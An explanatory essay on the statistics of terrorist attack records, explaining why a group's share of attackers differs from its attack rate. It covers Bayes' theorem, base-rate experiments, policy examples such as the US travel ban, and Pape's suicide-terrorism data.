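# Base Rates and Group Comparisons in Terrorist Attack Data

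## The question and the data used to answer it

Several universities, research institutes and police agencies compile lists of terrorist attacks or attackers from news reports, court papers and government returns. Officials, journalists and campaigners use these lists to compare religious, national, ethnic or political groups. Each list is an attack record, meaning a dataset of attacks or attackers. It contains nobody who did not attack, which causes most of the problems in comparing groups.

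People who consult these records tend to confuse three questions: which category accounts for most attacks, which group has the highest rate of attacking, and whether belonging to a group itself raises a person's chance of committing violence.

An analyst can find the category with the most attacks by counting the labels in an attack record. To calculate a rate, the proportion of a group's members who attack in a stated period, the analyst also needs the group's size from a census, survey or estimate. Even reliable rates for every group are not enough to determine the effect of membership, because groups also differ in age, sex, income, where their members live and what wars they have lived through, and any of these could explain a difference in rates. To separate the effect of membership from these factors, a researcher needs data on individuals, including many who never attacked anyone,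 in enough detail to compare people who are otherwise similar.

### Probability, with and without a condition

Suppose that a town has 1,000 inhabitants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and that ten inhabitants commit an attack in one year. All the figures are imaginary.

| | Attacked | Did not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 794 | 800 |
| Group B | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Whole town | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

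If every inhabitant in the pool is equally likely to be picked, the probability that a randomly picked inhabitant has some feature is the number of inhabitants in the pool who have it divided by the total number in the pool.

An unconditional probability is calculated over the whole town. The probability of picking an attacker, P(attacker), is 10 out of 1,000, or 1 per cent. The probability of picking a member of group B, P(B), is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 per cent. Writers call either of these a "base rate", which can be confusing, so they need separate names. P(attacker), the proportion of the population who attack, is the rarity base rate, and P(B), the proportion who belong to group B, is the size base rate.

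A conditional probability narrows the pool first and counts afterwards. The notation uses a vertical bar, read as "given": P(attacker | B) is the probability of picking an attacker given that the pick comes from group B. Only 200 people remain in the pool, four of them attackers, so the answer is 2 per cent. The general rule is

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y),

provided P(Y) is not zero. In the town, P(attacker and B) is 4 out of 1,000, or 0.004, and dividing by P(B), which is 0.2, gives 0.02 again. The same steps for group A give 6 out of 800, or 0.75 per cent. These two figures are the groups' rates. Swapping what stands on either side of the bar gives another quantity altogether, the group's share of attackers, P(B | attacker), which is 4 out of 10.

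So most of the town's attackers come from group A, but group B has the higher rate. These figures don't show whether membership of B makes anyone violent. Suppose that 150 members of A and 100 members of B are under 25, and that all ten attackers are among them. Then 4 per cent of the young people in each group attacked (6 of 150 in A and 4 of 100 in B), and the groups' overall rates differ only because a larger share of B is under 25.

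An attack record for this town would contain only the "Attacked" column. It would have ten entries, and nobody could calculate either rate from them.

### Terms that people dispute

There is no generally agreed definition of terrorism. The best-known research definition comes from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) maintains at the University of Maryland. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) defines a terrorist attack as the threatened or actual use of illegal force by a non-state actor to achieve a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear or coercion. An incident must be intentional, involve violence or an immediate threat of violence (including against property), and be carried out by a non-state actor. It must also meet at least two of three further criteria: it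 has a political, economic, religious or social goal, it is intended to coerce or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims, and it falls outside what the laws of war permit. START records which of these three criteria each incident meets, so users who prefer a stricter definition can exclude incidents that don't fit it.

European Union law instead relies on a 2017 directive that lists certain serious crimes and treats them as terrorist when the offender aims to seriously intimidate a population, unduly force a government to act, or destabilise a country's basic structures. Member states had to write this into their own law by September 2018, except Ireland and Denmark, which treaty protocols exempt. Even an agreed definition would not settle every case. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* points out that the features that mark an act as terrorism are hard to assess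 and hard to distinguish from those of other political violence and violent crime.

Extremism is defined even more loosely, since people use the word for beliefs as well as acts. EU law doesn't define violent extremism, but a Council of the EU document uses the term for acts that seriously threaten security without meeting the threshold for a terrorist offence. New kinds of extremism also appear before people agree on how to define them. According to *How the NVE Tracker Defines NVE*, from the Polarization & Extremism Research & Innovation Lab (PERIL), some analysts deny that "nihilistic violent extremism" is a distinct phenomenon, while others define it so broadly that it includes almost anyone who wants to cause large-scale harm.

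Compilers also differ on what separates an attack from a plot. The GTD counts an attack only if the attackers were "out the door", on their way to carry it out. It includes a planted bomb that fails to explode as an unsuccessful attack, but excludes scouting a target or buying supplies, which it treats as part of a plot. Europol, the European police agency, combines completed, failed and foiled attacks into a single total, so a European figure for "attacks" may include many cases that the GTD would exclude.

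An ideological category is a label for the cause an attacker acted for. Europol uses jihadist, right-wing, left-wing and anarchist, and ethno-nationalist and separatist, plus a remainder, and notes that the scheme has no legal or formal value. A demographic group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as age, sex, religion, ethnicity, nationality or country of birth, whatever their beliefs or conduct. "Jihadist" does not mean Muslim, "right-wing" attackers are not the same set of people as conservative voters or white citizens, and a separatist who kills in the name of a people does not necessarily have that people's support. When reporters name no organisation, GTD coders may enter a generic description such as "Protestant Extremists", but START cautions in the codebook that such labels do not describe the behaviour of a whole population or movement. Anyone who uses a count of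 ideological labels to make a claim about a demographic group is therefore adding an assumption that is not in the data.

### The main attack records

The GTD is the largest of them, with more than 200,000 attacks around the world since 1970. Each entry describes one event, giving the date, place, type of attack, weapon, target, numbers of dead and injured, any claim of responsibility and, where reports mention one, a motive. For perpetrators, it has fields for up to three group names, flags for doubtful attributions and for individuals with no known organisation, and the numbers who took part and whom police captured. It has no field for a perpetrator's religion, ethnicity or age.

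Staff compiled the Global Terrorism Database from news reports. Software filtered more than a million articles a day, and researchers read 8,000 to 16,000 of the remaining articles each month. An incident needed at least one independent, high-quality source to be included, so the record is thinner where good reporting is scarce. Data for 1993 are missing because the private security agency that first collected the data lost that year's index cards before START received them. START also warns that changes in the number of recorded attacks around the start of 1998, in April 2008 and around the start of 2012 may be partly due to changes in data collection.

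The GTD's published data stop in 2020. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database explain that funding ran out after staff had collected part of the data for 2021. START is looking for money to resume collection.

Alex Nowrasteh's list at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has one entry per attacker and includes only attackers who killed. *Politically Motivated Killers* (Nowrasteh, 2026) counts 208 attackers and 3,577 people murdered in the United States from 1975 to the end of 2025. Each entry records the date, the number of victims, a primary and sometimes a secondary ideology, and the attacker's country of citizenship at birth, which is the only demographic information on the list. Four researchers separately classified the ideologies as Islamism, right, left, foreign nationalism, separatism, or unknown or other.

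Nowrasteh's list is organised by attacker, which changes the counts. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people with bombs, in 1985, 1994 and 1995. Nowrasteh lists him once, under the date of the first killing, whereas the GTD's rule that a break in time or place makes a new incident would yield three entries. The GTD's death totals also include attackers who died in the incident, while Nowrasteh's exclude them.

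The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, keeps a dataset of attacks and plots in the United States, sorted by the perpetrator's ideology. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (McCabe, 2025) analysed it in September 2025. A dispute over method followed at once, and by October *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence* (Jensen and Cooter, 2025) had accused a newly published report on the subject of "fatal analytic flaws". New America, also in Washington, counts only people killed by terrorists in the United States since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The starting date matters a great deal because those attacks account for 2,979 of the 3,577 deaths on the Cato list.

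Unlike the compilers of all these other sources, Europol gets the numbers in its annual report from governments. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) gives 45 attacks in ten countries for 2025 (22 completed, 3 failed and 20 foiled) and 486 arrests in 21 countries, as member states reported them under their own laws. Eurojust, the EU's judicial agency, contributes the court results, 406 convictions and 99 acquittals. The report gives totals by country and ideology, without a public list of the incidents behind them, and breaks arrests down by sex, age and whether the suspect is an EU citizen. That is more demographic detail than the GTD has, but it describes suspects, many of whom police arrested for propaganda, membership or financing rather than for an attack.

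Late reporting can distort yearly attack counts for Europe. France once reported three years of attacks of one type together, and Europol's table lists all 70 under 2023, although 26 of them took place in 2021 and 2022.

### The loss of American federal funding

For the United States, START had begun to fill the gap after 2020 with a new database, Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V). It covers terrorism, premeditated hate crimes, planned violence at schools and workplaces, and mass attacks that grew out of personal grievances. Unlike the GTD, it includes foiled plots if the plotter had picked a target and taken at least one practical step, such as acquiring a weapon. The dashboard shows the number and ages of the perpetrators. The database also records the race or religion of private citizens whom attackers chose for that reason, so it is better suited to describing victims than perpetrators.

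The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funded T2V from February 2024 until it ended the grant in March 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, put the loss at roughly $3 million, citing The Washington Post, and reported that the department wrote in an email that the work "no longer effectuates Department priorities". A senior DHS official told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, that the reason was "biased and misleading data practices", and complained that the database had wrongly tied the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life to anti-immigration views. START objected in its *Statement on the cancellation of T2V*, calling the database the only public source of its kind and noting that Congress had directed the department to collect such data. START lost other grants too. Amy Pate wrote in its *Letter from the Director* that the grants terminated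 since mid-March came to about 40 per cent of the consortium's annual budget.

According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions* on T2V, subscriptions and licence fees now keep the dataset running. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026) counted 2,976 successful, failed and foiled events from 2023 to 2025. Under START's current terms, academic buyers get one download and 180 days of access to the data portal, and START's *August News* was still advertising the data in the summer of 2026. Checking a published claim against the underlying entries therefore costs money, which it did not in early 2025.

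The United States also lacks up-to-date official statistics. In 2019, Congress ordered the FBI and DHS to publish yearly figures on domestic terrorism. According to *Failure to Protect*, a July 2026 report by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that is fiercely critical of the Trump administration, the Biden administration published some of these reports but never the one due in 2024, and none has come out since. The report also recommends that DHS restore T2V's funding.

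## Two conditional probabilities that are easily confused

Attack records are enough to calculate a group's share of the attackers, but not its rate, which is the proportion of the group's members who are attackers. People who quote the share often draw conclusions about the rate. As president, Donald Trump tweeted that "nearly 3 in 4 individuals convicted of terrorism-related charges are foreign-born", a statistic from a report by the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Leaf Van Boven responded in Politico with a comparison to the NBA, according to the University of Oregon's *Psychology prof on how Trump uses statistics to mislead*. Close to 75 per cent of the league's basketball players are African-American, but fewer than 0.01 per cent of African-American men play in it. Similarly, about 75 per cent of people with terrorism-related convictions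 in US federal courts are foreign-born, but the chance that a given foreign-born person has engaged in terrorism is close to zero.

The inverse fallacy is treating the two probabilities as the same number. People can commit it even when they know the numbers differ. In 2013 the New Zealand politician Richard Prosser argued that Western airlines should not carry young men who are Muslims or look like Muslims. He accepted that most Muslims are not terrorists, but thought it "equally undeniable" that most terrorists are Muslims. Lumley (2013), in *Conditional probabilities*, called the argument self-refuting, because Prosser had stated that the two probabilities are nothing alike. Lumley added that most members of Pakistan's cricket team are Muslims, but most Muslims are not on the team. The objection holds whether or not most terrorists are Muslims.

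### Bayes' theorem from counts

In the imaginary town from the last section, group B's share of the attackers is 4/10 and its rate is 4/200. Both fractions count the same four people, so getting from the share to the rate means multiplying by 10 and dividing by 200:

4/10 × 10/200 = 4/200.

Dividing both the 10 and the 200 by the town's 1,000 inhabitants leaves the answer unchanged and turns them into the two base rates, 1 per cent for attackers and 20 per cent for members of B. The result is Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes:

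P(attacker | group) = P(group | attacker) × P(attacker) / P(group).

With the town's figures, the theorem gives P(attacker | group) = 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.02. The theorem also follows from the general rule for conditional probabilities. P(attacker and group) equals both P(group | attacker) × P(attacker) and P(attacker | group) × P(group), and dividing these two products by P(group) gives the theorem.

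Leaving aside groups with no attackers, for which both are zero, the share equals the rate only when P(attacker) equals P(group), that is, when the group has exactly as many members as the population has attackers. Attackers are so rare that the rate is far smaller than the share for any sizeable group.

### Group size and rarity

An analyst comparing the attack rates of two groups in the same population needs to know the groups' sizes but not how rare attackers are. If 1 per cent of the population are attackers, and group A makes up 80 per cent of the population and 60 per cent of the attackers, A's rate is 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.8, or 0.75 per cent. Group B, with the remaining 20 per cent of the population and 40 per cent of the attackers, has a rate of 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.2, or 2 per cent. The 0.01 cancels when the analyst divides one rate by the other, but the group sizes do not. A reader who knows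 only each group's share of the attackers will probably think A is the more violent group, although B's members attacked at more than two and a half times A's rate.

Krämer and Gigerenzer (2005), in *How to Confuse with Statistics*, collected examples of this mistake from the German press. The magazine Der Spiegel warned of German tourists because most of the foreign skiers who had accidents in one Swiss resort came from Germany, but so did almost all of the resort's foreign visitors. A newspaper called the German shepherd the most dangerous dog around because the breed accounted for 31 per cent of reported dog attacks. It did not report what proportion of dogs were German shepherds. The test that the journalists left out follows from Bayes' theorem:

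P(attacker | group) > P(attacker) exactly when P(group | attacker) > P(group).

A group's members attack at an above-average rate if, and only if, the group makes up a larger share of the attackers than of the population. Group B meets this condition, with 40 per cent of the attackers and 20 per cent of the population. Even a group that produced 90 per cent of the attackers would have a below-average rate if it made up 95 per cent of the population.

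The rarity of attackers affects how dangerous a group's members are in absolute terms. If the town grows to a million inhabitants, 200,000 of them in B, and still has ten attackers, four of them from B, then B's share of attackers is still 40 per cent and its members are still twice as likely to attack as the average inhabitant. But B's attack rate has fallen from 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000, and someone who knows only the share cannot tell the small town from the large one.

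The economist William Easterly satirized this second mistake in *Congressional Muslim Terrorism Hearings*, with an invented transcript in which a mathematician tries to explain conditional probability to an angry congressman. The witness puts the ratio of P(terrorist) to P(Muslim) at about 1 to 13,000, so even if 95.3 per cent of terrorists were Muslims, the probability that a Muslim is a terrorist would be 13,000 times smaller than that. The witness mistakenly gives this probability as 0.0007 per cent, but 95.3 per cent divided by 13,000 is about 0.007 per cent, the figure in Easterly's own postscript. The ratio is enough to show the mistake, but it combines the two base rates into one number, and comparing Muslims with another group would require the size of each group.

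### Experiments on neglected base rates

Psychologists began to study such mistakes in the laboratory in the early 1970s. Most of their work concerns the base-rate fallacy, a close relative of the inverse fallacy. People commit it when they judge a probability from evidence about the case and neglect how common the thing is in general. The two fallacies often lead to the same wrong answer, since a person who swaps the conditional probabilities in effect ignores both base rates.

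In the best-known experiment, Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of them, Dick, was 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. None of this bears on whether he is an engineer or a lawyer, so the right answers were 30 per cent in the first group and 70 per cent in the second. The median answer in both was 50 per cent. When participants had to judge a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30 and 70 per cent. Averaged over the five descriptions, the estimates were 50 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second. By Bayes' theorem,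 someone who answers 50 per cent when 30 of the 100 men are engineers should answer about 84 per cent when 70 are.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, that people judge probability by resemblance and consider only how much the man sounds like an engineer, is incomplete because people also neglect base rates in problems that involve no resemblance. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, used a problem very similar to comparing groups in attack data. Among people aged 25 to 35, the percentage who kill themselves is three times as large among single people as among married people, and 80 per cent of the age group are married. Of 100 people in the age group who kill themselves, how many are single?

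The participants had to work out a share from rates, the reverse of what a reader of an attack record needs to do. Of every 1,000 people in the age group, 200 are single and 800 married. With a suicide rate three times as high among single people, there are 600 (3 × 200) suicides among the single for every 800 among the married, so single people account for 43 per cent of the total. The median answer among 37 participants was 75 per cent, which would be correct if the two groups were equally large, and only six people gave an answer between 30 and 50 per cent. Bar-Hillel tried 14 versions of the problem on about 600 people, changing the numbers, the wording and the story. In every version, the most common answer was the one that ignored group size.

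People ignore the base rate because they think it irrelevant, according to Bar-Hillel, who developed this explanation further in a 1980 article with the same title. They rely on the information that seems most relevant, which is usually information that concerns the particular case or looks like a cause. They take a higher suicide rate among single people as a sign that something about being single leads to suicide, but see the number of single people as a mere statistic. To test this, Bar-Hillel compared two problems with identical arithmetic. In the first, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and 15 per cent green, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 green cabs green and mistakenly call 17 blue cabs green, so the probability that the cab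 was green is 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent. The median answer was 80 per cent. The second problem replaced the cabs with two motors, one of which had caused 85 per cent of past breakdowns, and the witness with a fallible testing device. In this version the base rate looks like a fact about the condition of each motor, and the median answer was 40 per cent.

A reader of an attack record is worse off than these participants because the record does not give the sizes of the groups. Bar-Hillel cites a 1973 experiment in which the psychologist Max Hammerton left the base rates out of a similar problem. His participants showed no sign of noticing that essential information was missing.

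Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) that people reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within a single population. They gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems, some in probabilities and some in counts. In one, students had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. In the probability version, 1 per cent of women of her age who go for screening have breast cancer, 80 per cent of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6 per cent of those without it. In the count version, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the 990 without it. The answer is 8 out of 103 (8 + 95), or 7.8 per cent. Students used the equivalent of Bayes' theorem in 16 per cent of their answers when they had the full information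 as probabilities and in 46 per cent when they had it as counts.

Percentages don't bring the same benefit, even when they describe real proportions. In a second study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people did no better with percentages than with probabilities. Attack data are well suited to counts. Readers can see that "four of the ten attackers belong to B" and "four of B's 200 members are attackers" refer to the same four people, but they can't see this from "40 per cent" and "2 per cent".

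Later research found a smaller gain from using counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of such experiments in which 24 per cent of people solved the problems with natural frequencies (counts) and 4 per cent with probabilities. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 people, who did better with counts than with probabilities only if the problem was also worded more clearly, for instance by stating after each number which people it referred to.

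Jonathan Koehler argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996) that researchers had oversold the fallacy. He reviewed the experiments and concluded that base rates are "almost always used", to a degree that depends on the task. People give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience, when the rates are given as frequencies, or when the rates are reliable and more informative than the details of the case. The experiment with the engineers partly supports this view, because the rise from 50 to 55 per cent was statistically significant. Koehler also doubted that Bayes' theorem is always the right standard. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, and an experimenter who marks an answer wrong may not have checked the assumptions behind the calculation or asked what the person was trying to achieve.

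Replies to Koehler were largely sympathetic. Gibbs agreed with the substance of his critique but not its tone, and a second commentary, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), accepted much of the critique but defended laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. The weaker claim that remains is that people often give base rates too little weight, especially when some other fact looks more specific or more like a cause. Koehler's remark about unreliable base rates also applies to attack data, since a group's size may be only an estimate and its number of attackers may be very small. This uncertainty is a reason to report a range of rates, but it does not justify using the share in place of the rate.

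### When people can see all the numbers

Most of these experiments asked people to work out a probability, so a wrong answer could be a failure of arithmetic. Van Boven, Ramos and colleagues (2019), in *It Depends*, removed the arithmetic by giving participants the share, the rate and both base rates, and asking which of the four was most important for judging a policy. Each policy restricted a large category of people or guns to prevent something rare. As an example of the reasoning they had in mind, the researchers cite the American commentator Ann Coulter, who called for the expulsion of non-citizen Muslims after the attacks of 11 September 2001: "Not all Muslims may be terrorists, but all terrorists are Muslims." They note that the second half is also false, because it leaves out domestic terrorism.

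The participants saw these statistics:

| | Asylum seekers and crime | Immigrants and terrorism | Assault weapons and mass shootings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share | 208 of 385 offenders | 72% of terrorist immigrants | 4 of 6 shooters |
| Group's rate | 200 of 20,000 asylum seekers | 0.00004% of immigrants from Muslim countries | 4 of 12 million owners |
| Rarity base rate | 385 of 38,461 residents | 0.00001% of immigrants | 6 of 100 million adults |
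| Size base rate | 20,000 of 38,461 residents | 17% of immigrants | 12 million of 100 million adults |

The first column comes from a July 2018 study of 307 students at three Israeli universities, which concerned ordinary crime in south Tel Aviv and a government plan to expel Eritrean and Sudanese asylum seekers. Asylum seekers made up 54 per cent of the offenders and 52 per cent of the residents. The study materials put the number of asylum seekers among the offenders at 208 in one line and 200 in another. With 208, the offending rate is 1.04 per cent for asylum seekers and 0.96 per cent for other residents; with 200, it is 1 per cent for both. Either way, asylum seekers' large share of the offenders almost entirely reflects their share of the residents.

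The other two columns come from a study of 576 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The policies were the Trump administration's travel ban, which restricted entry from seven countries, five of them with Muslim majorities, and a ban on assault weapons. Here the share does reflect a higher rate, because people from Muslim countries made up 72 per cent of terrorist immigrants but only 17 per cent of all immigrants. Their rate was about four times that of immigrants in general, but still only 1 in 2.5 million. The researchers took these figures from the Pew Research Center and from earlier work by Nowrasteh at the Cato Institute. They did not give the period the rate covers, which a reader would need to compare it with other rates.

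The percentages below are those who chose the share or the rate as most important. The rest chose one of the base rates.

| Policy | Stance | Share, own view | Rate, own view | Share, expert's view | Rate, expert's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expelling asylum seekers | Support | 56 | 10 | 46 | 20 |
| | Oppose | 19 | 49 | 32 | 36 |
| Travel ban | Support | 62 | 6 | 38 | 19 |
| | Oppose | 8 | 56 | 14 | 58 |
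| Assault weapons ban | Support | 56 | 9 | 35 | 25 |
| | Oppose | 14 | 53 | 19 | 46 |

Supporters of a restriction preferred the share and opponents preferred the rate, whichever party favoured the restriction. In the American sample, 80 per cent of Republicans and 19 per cent of Democrats supported the travel ban, while 78 per cent of Democrats supported the ban on assault weapons. Both sides rated the American statistics as fairly accurate, so the disagreement was not about the facts. Few people changed their minds after reading the numbers, with between 5 and 13 per cent of the Americans and about 7 per cent of the Israeli students switching sides on a policy.

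The American results make it unlikely that people simply differ in which kind of statistic they find convincing and choose their policies accordingly. Most participants, 359 of the 576, supported one ban and opposed the other, and 62 per cent of these chose the share for one policy and either the rate or the rarity base rate for the other. Van Boven and colleagues believe that people treat the choice of a statistic as part of an argument. In four further studies, they asked participants which number they would put in a letter to their senator or prime minister, and the answers followed nearly the same pattern. The researchers did not manipulate anyone's stance, though, so they can't rule out that the preference for a statistic sometimes comes first.

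The last two columns of the table show people's choices when the researchers asked them to answer as an unbiased policy expert would. The gap between the two sides narrowed for all three policies. The narrowing was clear in the American study but fell just short of conventional statistical significance in the Israeli one (p = 0.07 for the share and 0.06 for the rate). Among the 576 Americans, the proportion who chose the share for one policy and the rate or rarity base rate for the other fell from 44 to 29 per cent. Answering as an expert made the travel ban's supporters less likely to choose the share, but only 19 per cent of them chose the rate, which the researchers thought was the correct statistic, while 43 per cent chose one of the base rates.

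Skill with numbers, measured with a 15-item test, did not narrow the gap between the two sides. In the Israeli study it had no detectable effect, possibly because almost all the students scored highly. In the American study the gap was wider among people with better scores. More numerate supporters of a ban were more likely than other supporters to choose the share, and more numerate opponents were more likely than other opponents to choose the rate. When people answered as an expert would, those with better scores were more likely to choose the rate whichever side they were on. Some of them apparently saw the case for the rate but did not apply it to their own opinion.

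Natural frequencies don't solve this problem either. The pattern was the same for the Israeli students and the participants who judged the weapons ban, who saw counts, as for those who judged the travel ban, who saw percentages. Counts help people calculate a probability, but these participants already had every number they needed.

### Which number a policy decision needs

Van Boven and colleagues argue that the relevant probability for judging the risk of terrorism under severe limits on Muslim immigration is the probability that a Muslim immigrant is a terrorist, not the probability that a terrorist immigrant is Muslim. They give the example of a basketball scout. About 75 per cent of NBA players are Black, but only about 0.0023 per cent of Black men in the United States play in the NBA, so a scout who started by identifying Black men would have to look at about 43,000 of them for each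 player he found.

The example is about searching, however, while the travel ban is about excluding. A league that excluded Black men would lose three-quarters of its players, which is the share, not the rate. Likewise, if a government kept out everyone from a group and nothing else changed, the share would be the proportion of attacks prevented.

In the imaginary town, expelling group B would remove four of the ten attackers, or 40 per cent, along with 196 people who attacked nobody. Now suppose that the town also contains a small group C, with 50 members and one attacker. Its rate is 2 per cent, the same as B's, so expelling C would also remove 50 people for every attacker, but it would remove only one of the ten attackers. Expelling groups with equal rates can thus remove very different shares of the attackers. Groups with very different rates can also account for the same share. In the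 larger town of a million inhabitants, expelling B would again remove 40 per cent of the attackers, but it would remove 50,000 people for each one instead of 50.

So the researchers are wrong that the share is the less useful number for predicting how far attacks would fall, but they are right that it is a poor guide to whether the restriction is worthwhile. The share could be 72 per cent whether there were many attackers or few. Suppose a country admits a million immigrants a year and the study's figures apply. About 170,000 of the immigrants would come from Muslim countries. At a rate of 1 terrorist in 2.5 million, turning them all away would keep out one terrorist about every 15 years.

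The share is also only an upper limit on what a ban could prevent. The 72 per cent refers to terrorist immigrants, so a ban on immigration would not stop attackers born in the United States, and the actual travel ban covered only some Muslim-majority countries. Some people who were turned away might attack elsewhere. Similarly, four of the six mass shooters in the study's figures owned an assault weapon, but someone who could not buy one might use another gun, so a ban might prevent far fewer than two-thirds of the shootings.

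To judge whether an exclusion is worth its price, a government has to put the number of people it excludes beside the harm it prevents. If every exclusion costs about the same and every attacker would do about the same harm, the exclusion is worthwhile when

rate × harm per attacker > cost per person excluded.

This break-even condition does not depend on the share. With the travel ban's figures, a government that valued keeping out one terrorist at $1 billion would break even if each exclusion cost $400, counting the losses to the people it turned away, their families and their employers. The share matters when the government compares the exclusion with other measures, because a restriction can satisfy the condition and still prevent almost none of the attacks. A sound decision therefore uses the rate, the share, the total number of attacks and a judgement of the costs.

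Van Boven and colleagues accept that people who understand the probabilities perfectly may still support a restriction if they care little about the welfare of refugees or the right to own assault weapons. They do not call such support irrational. Easterly mentions that persecuting innocent Muslims could help al-Qaeda to recruit, a harm that supporters of exclusion may overlook. When the rate is very low, very little recruitment would cancel the benefit of exclusion. At a rate of 1 in 2.5 million, one new attacker for every 2.5 million people excluded would be enough.

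## Shares of attacks and rates per head

A government that wants to judge a restriction by a group's attack rate cannot get that rate from an attack record, even a complete one, because the record leaves out everyone who did not attack. Inferring the rate from the record anyway is an error that social scientists call selection on the outcome, or sampling on the dependent variable, which means drawing conclusions about what makes something happen by looking only at cases in which it happened.

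### Selection on the outcome

In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, Pape (2003) set out to collect every suicide attack in the world from 1980 to 2001. All but ten of the 188 attacks aimed to make a state, usually a democracy, withdraw its forces from land the attackers saw as their own. The Tamil Tigers, a Marxist group in Sri Lanka, carried out 75 of them, more than any other organisation, so Pape rejected religious fanaticism as the explanation. He concluded that foreign occupation and suicide terrorism were closely associated, and warned against conquering countries to change their politics.

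*Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues, 2008) argues that that conclusion does not follow from the data. Pape had found that 178 of 188 suicide attacks, or 94.7 per cent, were about an occupation. His argument needed the probability that an attack about an occupation is a suicide attack, and the same probability for attacks about anything else. Calculating these from his figure requires the proportion of all attacks that were about an occupation, and Pape had looked only at suicide attacks.

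He did cite a total of 4,155 terrorist attacks of all kinds for the period, so 3,967 were not suicide attacks. His data did not cover the motives behind those 3,967, so Ashworth and colleagues worked out the two most extreme possibilities.

| If the other 3,967 attacks were | Suicide attacks among attacks about occupation | Suicide attacks among the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| all about occupation | 178 of 4,145 (4.3%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | −95.7 points |
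| never about occupation | 178 of 178 (100%) | 10 of 3,977 (0.3%) | +99.7 points |

Pape's data fit both rows, and everything in between, equally well. If 94.7 per cent of the other attacks were also about an occupation, there would be no association. The article gives the upper limit as 94.4 points, but its counts yield 99.7; this error does not affect the argument. For religious extremism the limits are about −97 and +98 points.

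Ashworth and colleagues also imagine the opposite case, in which religious extremists are a small minority of terrorist groups and use only suicide attacks, while other groups use them occasionally. A list of suicide attacks would still include many by non-religious groups, so a reader might conclude that religion has little to do with the tactic, even though every religious group uses it.

Pape rejected the criticism in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), arguing that his sample could not be biased because he had collected every suicide attack. Ashworth and colleagues replied in a rejoinder that his list covered the wrong things, and that they had never called it incomplete. They gave the example of a medical examiner who notices that all 16 people who died in a small city last week drank beverage X, which is water. The examiner suspects the drink because, if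 a coin toss decided who drank it, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 55,000. But the coin toss assumes that only half the city drinks water. He should have compared the deaths with the proportion of living people who drink it.

Pape also argued that occupation was a necessary condition for suicide terrorism. The rejoinder answers that leaving the house is a necessary condition for being hit by a bus, but that this does not justify staying indoors. Patterns in a list of attackers may not last. From 1980 to 1986, Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, carried out every suicide attack except one by an unidentified group. A researcher using Pape's method in 1986 might therefore have concluded that only Shia extremists carried out such attacks, but the Tamil Tigers, who were not Shia, began doing so the next year.

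A list of attackers can still disprove a claim about all attackers. One Marxist group's 75 suicide attacks refute the idea that only religious fanatics carry them out, and Ashworth and colleagues credit Pape's data with undermining such stereotypes. To estimate how strongly a factor is associated with attacks, they suggest either collecting cases without attacks too, or combining the list with outside data on how common the factor is. Someone comparing demographic groups is often better placed than Pape was to use outside data, because censuses cover birthplace, age and citizenship but not terrorists' motives.

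### The rate ratio

The rate ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of a stated comparison group, here everyone else in the same population. Let s be the group's share of the attackers and p its share of the population. Everyone else accounts for 1 − s of the attackers and 1 − p of the population. By Bayes' theorem,

group's rate = s × P(attacker) / p

everyone else's rate = (1 − s) × P(attacker) / (1 − p).

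Dividing the group's rate by everyone else's cancels P(attacker):

rate ratio = [s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)].

The numerator is the number of attackers from the group for each attacker from outside it, and the denominator is the number of members for each non-member. An analyst can therefore use raw counts instead of percentages. In the imaginary town, group B has 4 attackers and 200 members, while group A has 6 attackers and 800 members. The result is (4/6) / (200/800), or 2.67, which is B's rate of 2 per cent divided by A's rate of 0.75 per cent.

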